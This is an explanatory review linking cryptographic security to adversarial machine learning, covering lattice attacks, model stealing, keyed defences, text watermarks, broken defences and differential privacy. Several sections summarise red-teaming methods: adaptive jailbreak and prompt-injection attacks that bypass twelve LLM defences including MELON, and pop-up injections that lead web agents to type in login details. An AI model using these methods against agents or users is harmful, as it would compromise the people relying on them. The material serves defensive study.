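The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) sounded more alarmed. Just before the papers came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". This is compatible with the panel's assessment, because theorists call a problem hard if the work needed to solve it grows fast enough as the problem gets larger. Someone who uses ML-KEM needs to know how much work it takes at one particular size.

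Theory and practice diverged even further in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) recounts in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The hypothesis was that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Koblitz and Menezes had warned against taking too much comfort from theorems that have little bearing on actual key sizes, but people can also be too alarmed by such theorems.

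NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Both NIST and the panel want the move to those standards to continue, and the panel points out that a quantum computer could break the systems being replaced with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The panel also recommends standards based on more varied mathematics, even if less efficient. According to Otto, NIST has already chosen HQC as a backup for this purpose. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give attackers less to exploit.

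### The weaknesses nobody has published

On 2 December 2026, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA (the main US codebreaking agency) and two other agencies announced a separate problem. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

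Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not identify the affected algorithms.

Outsiders have searched the NSA's advice for clues. It tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but accepts RSA with long keys as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curves and RSA keys. Matishak and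 Martin (2026) also note in *Feds* that the new guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken. SMBlog takes the advice on RSA to suggest that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, a problem people have studied for about 350 years.

Even if Valsorda is right, a weakness would not necessarily let just anyone read web traffic today. The best published attacks on a 256-bit curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, about 280 trillion times fewer, cryptographers would consider the curve broken, but recovering each key would still be very expensive. Valsorda thinks the agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" may point to a situation like this, in which only a few organisations could afford the attack for now.

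Goldwasser, who helped to define semantic security 44 years earlier, took up the question of how to handle such discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from systems withstanding rigorous scrutiny, and that AI is a powerful new way to provide it. In Goldwasser's view, researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but slowing the research itself would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

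Keeping an attack secret for a while is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle, which concerns the secrecy of designs, and the designs of elliptic curves are public. But secrecy is still a problem here, because cryptographers normally trust an assumption when they can see who has attacked it and how far they got, and at the moment they can't see the most important results. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement names no algorithms and doesn't seem to address the private findings.

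### Replacing the broken part

Kerckhoffs wanted a key that the correspondents could change at will. CIRG now recommends making whole algorithms similarly easy to change, so that engineers can quickly replace one that fails. In the meantime, it encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. The NSA used to advise against hybrids, according to Valsorda, but now allows one that pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve.

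Replacement is still slow. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to change key agreement in their most important systems, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole move. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Hurst points out that anyone who recorded traffic before the change will still have a copy to decrypt later. Adding a new signature system doesn't help much until everyone stops accepting the old one, because an attacker who can forge the old signatures can still fool any computer that trusts them. The DROWN attack similarly exploited servers that still accepted SSL 2.

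The replacements could fail too. Schneier writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum algorithm, eleven years after the method behind it was published.

Strictly speaking, cryptographers have left the arms race only with Shannon's one-time key, but they have made it much smaller. An attacker who wants to read well-encrypted traffic has to solve one of a few publicly known problems, find a mistake in the software or its surroundings, or find someone who still uses an old version. Formal definitions made it possible to state and study the first task, while dealing with the other two took decades of engineering. The designers of a web server can list the mathematical problems it depends on and prepare a substitute for each,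 but nobody can yet make such a list for a spam filter.

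## Does keeping a model or its defence secret help?

A company that can't prove its spam filter is secure can still keep it secret. Kerckhoffs' principle allows secrets that are short and replaceable, like a cipher's key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues, 2019) sets two similar conditions for machine learning. Defenders must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and attackers must not be able to extract any information about the secret by querying the system.

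A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input meets both conditions, even if everyone knows how it draws them. A defence that adds the same secret number to every output does not, because an attacker who knows that the answer should be 70 and sees the system return 73 can work out that the secret is 3.

### Why weights make a poor key

The most obvious secret in a learned model is its parameters, also called weights. Replacing the billions of weights in a large model requires expensive retraining, and even that may not help, because a new model trained on the same data tends to make many of the same mistakes. Some developers also publish their weights.

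Attackers can recover part of a model's weights through ordinary queries. A language model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In OpenAI's ada model, the list had 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary had about 50,000 entries, so every set of scores was a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. Someone who collected enough sets could count the patterns and reconstruct the layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for ada and a larger model, babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The final layer is only one of many, so most of each model stayed secret.

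Attackers seldom need the exact weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap, accurate imitations of commercial OpenAI and Cohere models that help search engines match passages to queries. Someone with an imitation could write passages that rank highly on it and expect them to rank highly on the original too. Attacks that carry over from one model to another are called transferable. Attackers may not have to query the target, since they can often train a substitute on the same public data, and the operator then sees nothing suspicious until the attack arrives.

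### Hiding the gradient

Other defences were designed to hide the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each part of the input. One version of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, rounded its inputs to eight levels. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, each level covers 32 values, so changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect. The calculated gradient was therefore zero, and attacks that relied on it made no progress. Sabre appeared to classify 90% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that changing one line of code to make the attack ignore the rounding reduced accuracy to 0%, even with the rounding restored for the final test.

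The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that hiding the gradient doesn't remove the inputs that fool the model. Attackers can still find them by watching how the model's answers change as the input changes, or by using a substitute model. In an example from Papernot, attacks prepared on a different model did more damage to a model trained on altered inputs than attacks calculated on that model itself.

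### What attackers gain from knowing about a defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target model has a defence against altered inputs. Their attacker cannot see or query the target and prepares every image on a substitute model.

They ran nine published attacks using 181 image classifiers, 18 as substitutes and 163 as targets. Some classifiers were for CIFAR-10 and others for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

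On average, attacks worked better when the substitute matched the target, meaning that both had defences or neither did. The table gives the average share of images the targets got wrong. Fenaux and colleagues tried three defended substitutes on each dataset, and the last column uses the one with the smallest gain from matching.

| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitutes | Gain from matching |
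|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70–28.21% | 49.20 points |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43–21.28% | 4.61 points |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58–32.38% | 25.05 points |
| Defended, ImageNet | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75–32.72% | 1.71 points |

Matching matters more than ten times as much when the target is undefended. Leaving a model undefended and hoping that attackers guess wrong would still be unwise, because one of the attacks, LGV, made undefended CIFAR-10 models get as many as 95% of images wrong even when it used a defended substitute. LGV continues to train its substitute, which may undo the substitute's defence.

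Matching also had some large effects on defended targets that the averages don't show. An attack called VNI-FGSM added 3.40 percentage points to the error of defended CIFAR-10 models when it used an undefended substitute, and 17.19 points when it used a defended one. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, so they had badly underestimated such attacks. Two of the weakest attacks, however, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used an undefended substitute.

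Fenaux and colleagues then compared two games. In one, the defender and the attacker choose their models at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice. In the other, the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

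A defender who must disclose the choice of model does best to pick the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. Without disclosure, the defender does best to pick at random, using the undefended model 21.53% of the time. Randomizing helps because the undefended model does slightly better against an attacker who expects a defended one. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses, so disclosure raises it by 0.34 percentage points.

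Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. This doesn't contradict Kerckhoffs's principle, because their second game lets the defender announce only a definite choice. A defender could instead announce the 21.53% policy and keep only the random draws secret. The error rate would still be 36.07%, so disclosing the policy would not hurt the defender. The same holds in all 18 cases, by a basic theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

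Secrecy does make attacks harder, and its effect could be larger than these small figures, since the study covers disclosing only one fact.

### The case for openness

Hall and colleagues had argued for openness a year earlier, mostly because of its effects over time. When outsiders can examine a system, they find and publish its flaws, and other designers learn what to avoid. For example, organisations used to release sensitive records with the names removed, believing this made the records anonymous. They became more cautious after outsiders identified people in data from AOL and Netflix.

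Publishing models and code helps other researchers find mistakes, a benefit that a game with a fixed set of defences can't capture. To show that earlier benchmarks were misleading, Fenaux and colleagues needed defended models that other researchers had published. Sabre's designers had released their code, which made it possible to find the faulty line.

Hall and colleagues argue from the history of computer security and don't measure how much openness helps machine learning. They also point out differences between the two fields. Publishing a model can expose the private data it was trained on, a risk that doesn't arise when publishing a cipher's design. Publishing the measure that a system optimises can make the system easier to game, and they know of no good parallel in security. Their case is therefore stronger for publishing how a defence works than for publishing weights or training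 data.

### Image classifiers with a secret key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) cites Kerckhoffs and proposes a classifier that transforms its inputs using a secret key. The attacker may know the design and the training data, and may see the classifier's answers, but doesn't have the key.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, adapted the idea to more complex images. In one design, they divided each picture into small blocks, shuffled the values in every block into the same secret order, which serves as the key, and trained the classifier on the shuffled pictures. A 4 × 4-pixel block in three colours has 48 values, which gives 48! possible orders, or about 10⁶¹. The operator can change the key by retraining the model.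 Their best design, which used encryption instead of shuffling, correctly classified 91.48% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 92.30% of unaltered ones.

Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues broke the shuffling design without finding the key (*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, 2022). They had the trained classifier and the training data, as the design's threat model allowed. They replaced the scrambling step with their own component and trained that component until the classifier labelled ordinary images correctly. This gave them a working model they could attack by the usual methods. The resulting images also fooled the original model, reducing its accuracy from about 97% to 0%.

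The huge number of keys did not protect the classifier, just as it does not protect a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Unlike a cipher, whose output changes completely with the key, a classifier must label a cat as a cat whatever its key is. This gives attackers a further advantage, because they know most of the right answers in advance and can train a substitute model to produce them.

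Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, with a 64-bit key, though they didn't claim it was secure. It classified 93% of ordinary images correctly with the right key and about 30% with a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would get 10%, so even a wrong key preserves some useful information. Under their strongest attacks, accuracy was about 35%.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, accept that well-designed attacks can get around the earlier keyed defence, which two of them helped create. They list its accuracy on ImageNet as 10.06% when the attacker trains a copy using a guessed key. Their new version scored about 70% against such an attacker, but they say it needs more testing against adaptive attacks. The operator must now also keep the weights of the first and last layers secret, but can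 retrain those layers in a single pass through the data. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) proposes adding secret elements to the input of an image model, and leaves open how much attackers could infer about them.

### Watermarks with a secret key

Keys have worked much better in watermarks for generated text, which let a company recognise what its model wrote. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and drawing one at random. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, make most of these draws with numbers from a pseudorandom function. This function combines a secret key with some of the earlier text, and its output looks random to anyone without the key.

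Suppose a text has 100 places where the model was equally likely to choose either of two words. Someone with the key can recompute the number for each place and see which word it would have led the model to choose. A watermarked text matches at all 100 places, while a text written without the key would match at about 50 and has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching at all 100.

If the numbers depended only on the key and the position in the text, the model would always give the same answer to a repeated question, and users would notice. So each answer begins with truly random draws, and the function uses that opening to generate the later numbers.

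Christ and colleagues define security with a game much like the one for encryption. The attacker sends any prompts they like and tries to tell whether the answers come from the watermarked model or the original. They prove by reduction that anyone who could tell the difference could also tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is a standard assumption in cryptography.

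Christ and colleagues also prove that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. This matters to students, some of whom have been falsely accused because of less reliable detectors. Earlier watermarks had weaker guarantees, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) concludes that several are detectable without the key.

This key meets both conditions from 2019. The operator can replace it without retraining the model, and attackers can't learn anything useful about it from queries unless they break the pseudorandom function.

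The watermark requires that the model could have given a different answer. Christ and colleagues measure how unpredictable an answer is in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the model would give that exact answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about 20 bits. If a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, that answer has zero bits, and any watermark would be detectable because it would have to change the answer.

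A watermark's undetectability, like the secrecy of a message, can be defined without considering what the text means. But a company also wants its watermark to survive editing, and that goal involves meaning because an attacker wants to remove the watermark without making the text worse. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark, even one with a secret key, can withstand an attacker who can judge a text's quality and reach very different texts of equal quality through small random changes.

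Christ and colleagues' scheme is also vulnerable to much simpler attacks. In one, the user asks the model to insert emojis throughout its answer and then deletes them, which disrupts the text the detector needs.

Cryptographers have since worked on watermarks that survive a limited number of edits. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for this even when the person editing the text knows the key. The method relies on pseudorandom codes, which look random but which someone with the key can still read after some of the symbols have changed. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), cryptographers have built such codes on a more specific assumption, that a large set of equations in 0s and 1s is very hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong.

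## Why have so many defences been broken?

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly gathered recent defences, designed an attack for each, and broken nearly all of them. Sabre, a typical case, failed after an attacker changed one line of code.

### Three rounds with image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images. One method added an eleventh answer, "altered", to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it on examples of altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. But the eleventh answer is an output like the other ten, so an attacker who knows about it can search for a change that avoids it too. Such attacks succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Against informed attackers, five of the ten methods gave no extra protection, three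 gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference, all of which supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven hid the gradient in some way, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven drew fresh random numbers for every input, which satisfies the conditions for a good secret key, but the researchers didn't need to predict the numbers. They averaged the gradient over many draws and found changes to the input that worked for most draws.

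By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 of these defences and broke them all. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler and used only known tools, but no single attack worked on every defence. Under attack, most of the defended models were no more accurate than models without the defence.

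These designers did have an exact goal, since they stated how much an attacker could change an image, and the attacker won by causing a wrong answer within that limit. This resembles a security game, and it made their claims easy to check. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of the 13 defences, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply. The designers had no proof, only a list of attacks that had failed. Papernot's first premise is incomplete as advice for machine learning, because a definition helps people find out quickly that a defence is broken but doesn't give them one that works.

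### The defence that survived

Adversarial training was the main defence that survived. For each training image, developers attack the current model to find the permitted change that most increases its error. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error on the altered image, and repeat with new attacks as the model changes. The best-known version, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), begins by specifying exactly which attacks the model should resist.

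In Athalye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this model kept 47% accuracy when each colour value could change by about 8 steps out of 256. Six of the seven defences that hid the gradient fell to 9% or less. Training on fresh attacks seems to matter. A variant that needed less computation took some of its altered images from a different model and used weaker attacks on the current one. It kept only 15% accuracy, even though the attacker could change the images only half as much.

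Even so, 47% means that attackers could fool the model on more than half of the images. That figure isn't guaranteed either, because the search for the worst change is itself an attack and can miss changes that would fool the model. Certified methods replace the search with a proof. The protection also applies mainly to the changes used in training. A model trained to resist slight changes to every pixel may still fail when someone changes a few pixels a lot. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly says that adversarial training holds up in tests but works poorly for large models, doesn't carry over to other threat models, and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

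### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

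The attacks came from four families, and Nasr and colleagues chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the wording would bring the model closer to the forbidden answer.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they come closer to succeeding.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts again and again, using the defended system's responses as feedback.
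- In an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

| Approach | Defences | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions that stress the real task or tell the model to refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Train the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filter the text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90–94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
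| Run a hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON up to 95% |

The figures for the added instructions and filters against prompt injection come from tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks often succeeded far more frequently than in earlier tests. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, and the search attack raised it to 96%.

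A search attack on Llama 3.3 defended by MELON succeeded in 76% of cases even when the attacker did not know how the defence worked. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. When the attacker knew the full design, the search found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

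A 95% success rate means that the attacker found at least one working attack in 95% of the scenarios, with up to 800 attempts allowed in each, not that 95% of attempts worked. The contest gives a better idea of the effort needed because it recorded every submission. In one scenario, people fooled an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 11.1% of their submissions, or about one in 9. With MELON, the figure was 0.4%, or one in 250. This difference matters if every attempt costs money or risks getting the attacker caught, but a program can easily make 250 attempts. Other defences didn't increase the number of attempts needed even this much. With the PromptGuard filter, people's success rate went up on five of the six models tested. A filter that only blocks text can't make a model easier to fool, so the increase probably reflects who was trying and how hard.

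The search attack was less successful against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, succeeding in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger computing budget to raise these figures, though they didn't test this. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

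The filters also interfered with ordinary users' work, as Lampson warned security could. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its normal tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

### Trying again

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive attacker learns from the defence's responses and gets more than one attempt. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated these two effects. Their strongest defence for Qwen, a small open model, added safety instructions to each request and then had the model review its own answer. Against this defence, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded on 9.7% of 300 harmful requests, while an attacker with ten attempts at each request succeeded on 45.0%.

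Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's answers, and learned only that each attempt had failed, still succeeded on 41. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 64% of the time. The real figure was lower, presumably because the defence is much stronger on some requests than on others. Even so, testing a single attempt is a poor way to judge the security of a service that lets users keep trying. The defence also made Qwen refuse 19.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6%.

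*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker controlled a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a harmful page or download. A language model had up to ten rounds to revise each pop-up, using feedback from the defence.

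The attacker achieved the final goal, such as getting the agent to type in login details, in an average of 91.99% of runs for agents that read a page's code and 91.87% for those that see only the screen. These averages are weak evidence of the effect of adaptation, because the original pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences hardly reduced that. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had appeared to work. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, had held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate on the code-reading agent, but the revised pop-ups succeeded in 80.6% of runs.

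Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on their own attack pages. It reduced the attackers' success rate to 0%, but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent and the set of pop-ups. They compare the 0% with results for the original pop-ups, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an attacker adapted to the new detector.

### Reading the record

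Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, suspects that the literature makes defenders look worse than they are. Sixteen overviews of the field cited 644 papers mainly about attacks and 518 mainly about defences. Zhang argues that an attack can be published if it works once under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work everywhere. Companies may also have effective defences that they don't describe in public.

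The complaint about favourable conditions applies less to the studies of image classifiers, which tested each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen. Selection bias is a more serious worry, since failed attempts to break a defence are seldom published. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their 13 defences before they knew the results and reporting all of them.

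The studies also left out some of the strongest candidates. Athalye and colleagues set aside two defences that came with proofs. Nasr and colleagues skipped systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted material, because injected text could not change the plan and the attacks would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems put the defence outside the model and suit fewer tasks. The studies are therefore strong evidence that surviving known attacks means little, but they can't show that every defence will fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they broke might improve robustness in another form. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence isn't proved secure when a test fails to break it.

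### Encryption in name only

Some designers have used the language of cryptography without its proofs. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for hospitals, for example, to train a shared model without revealing their patients' scans. InstaHide mixes each private image with several others, some from a large public collection, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Huang and colleagues called this encryption with a "one-time secret key" because they drew new images and signs each time. Training on the resulting images reduced accuracy only slightly, from 94.8% to about 90% on CIFAR-10.

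The argument for security was that an attacker would have to find out which public images had gone into the mix. With ten million public images and two in each mix, there are roughly 10¹⁴ combinations to try. Huang and colleagues linked this search to a problem that computer scientists believe is hard, but only in the worst case, where the "images" can be any lists of numbers. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that this doesn't show that the search is hard for ordinary pictures. The security argument for Merkle and Hellman's knapsack encryption had the same gap.

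Carlini's other main objection was that InstaHide had no definition of privacy, so nobody could say what would count as breaking it. Huang and colleagues called the encrypted versions of different images "indistinguishable", which in cryptography means that no feasible attacker can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Their evidence was that graphs of the pixel values looked alike and passed a statistical test.

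They did publish a challenge, with 5,000 encryptions of 100 private images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. They began by ignoring the signs. If a value of 0.3 is equally likely to appear as 0.3 or −0.3, its sign carries no information, but its size is still visible. In a one-time pad, by contrast, the random key could turn any message into any other of the same length. The attackers then trained a network to recognise when two encryptions contained the same private image, sorted the 5,000 into groups, and solved for the image that each group had in common. Carlini estimated that the computing cost less than $20.

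The current version of the InstaHide paper says the method is lightweight and not meant to be as strong as RSA. Carlini complains that the designers said this only after the break. A small arms race followed the break. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that randomly altering the images before mixing them easily defeated the original attack, and then broke the altered version too.

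Carlini and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can meet cryptographers' standard for encryption. Suppose an attacker chooses two sets of *n* training examples that differ in one example, and sees one of the sets in encoded form. If a model trained on the encoded data can do even slightly better than chance, then for some pairs of sets the attacker can tell which was encoded, with an advantage over guessing of at least some constant divided by *n*. This advantage is small for a large dataset, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

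A cipher can hide everything from anyone without the key, but that standard doesn't work for encoded training data, because a learning algorithm without the key still has to be able to learn from the data. A workable definition has to allow a limited leak, as differential privacy does.

### Proving that one trained a model

In the other case, Hengrui Jia, Papernot and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, a protocol that lets a company show that it trained a model and didn't steal it. During training, the company regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between saves. A judge later picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps, and checks that the results match the saved parameters. The same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the judge has to allow some error.

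Jia and colleagues claimed that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. They supported this by analysing several ways to forge one and finding that each took too much work. They had no reduction showing that every forgery requiring less work would solve a problem people believe to be hard.

A year later Rui Zhang and colleagues forged records with much less work than training takes. A thief who has the finished model can make up the earlier saves, but needs data that would lead from each one to the next. Zhang and colleagues produced that data by adjusting training examples until the judge's calculation gave the desired result, the same way attackers alter an image to fool a classifier.

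In 2022 Congyu Fang, Jia, Papernot and colleagues published forgeries that took even less computation, in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. One weakness was the judge's allowance for error. Suppose the judge accepts any result within a distance of 1 from the saved parameters, and the stolen model is at a distance of 100 from a random starting point. The thief can invent 200 saves in a straight line between the two, each half a unit from the last, and claim to have trained in extremely small steps. When the judge repeats a step, the parameters hardly move, so they end up about half a unit from the next save and pass.

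A stricter limit would stop this forgery, but to set one, the judge would need to know how much honest training can vary. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without first solving open problems about how deep networks learn.

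## What does differential privacy show about formal guarantees?

Proof-of-learning failed partly because nobody knows how much honest training can vary. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on understanding how a network learns. It is the strongest evidence for Papernot's optimism, and it also came out of an arms race.

### Names removed, people found

Organisations used to protect personal data by deleting names. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney matched "anonymous" hospital records from Massachusetts to a public voter register, and she later calculated that postcode, date of birth and sex could single out 87% of Americans. One response was k-anonymity, which requires each combination of identifying details to occur in at least *k* records. The publisher has to guess which details an attacker might know.

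Netflix then released film ratings by 500,000 subscribers. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates up to two weeks off, could usually find that person's whole record. Any film could be the detail that identified someone, so Netflix could not have listed the dangerous films in advance.

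Language models have since made such attacks cheap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 67% of them, at $1 to $4 each, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had all publicly linked to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than most. Even so, a publisher who removed enough detail to stop attackers in 2008 may not have removed enough to stop them in 2026.

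Trained models can also leak information about their training data. The clinic's model is more confident about the clinic's own patients, and language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word.

### The definition

Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* starts with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user therefore says yes 75% of the time, and anyone else 25%. Nobody can be sure whether a particular person who says yes uses drugs, but the researcher can still estimate how many people do. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. That leaves about 150 yeses among roughly 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

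A yes is three times as likely from a drug user as from anyone else, and differential privacy limits ratios of this kind. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In the survey, δ is zero and e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy. In machine learning, *M* is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model.

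The δ allows for a chance of failure, which has to be very small. A company that picked one of its million customers at random and published their complete file would satisfy the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of one in a million. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether someone's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities, and if δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. The table shows how certain the attacker can become:

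| ε | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
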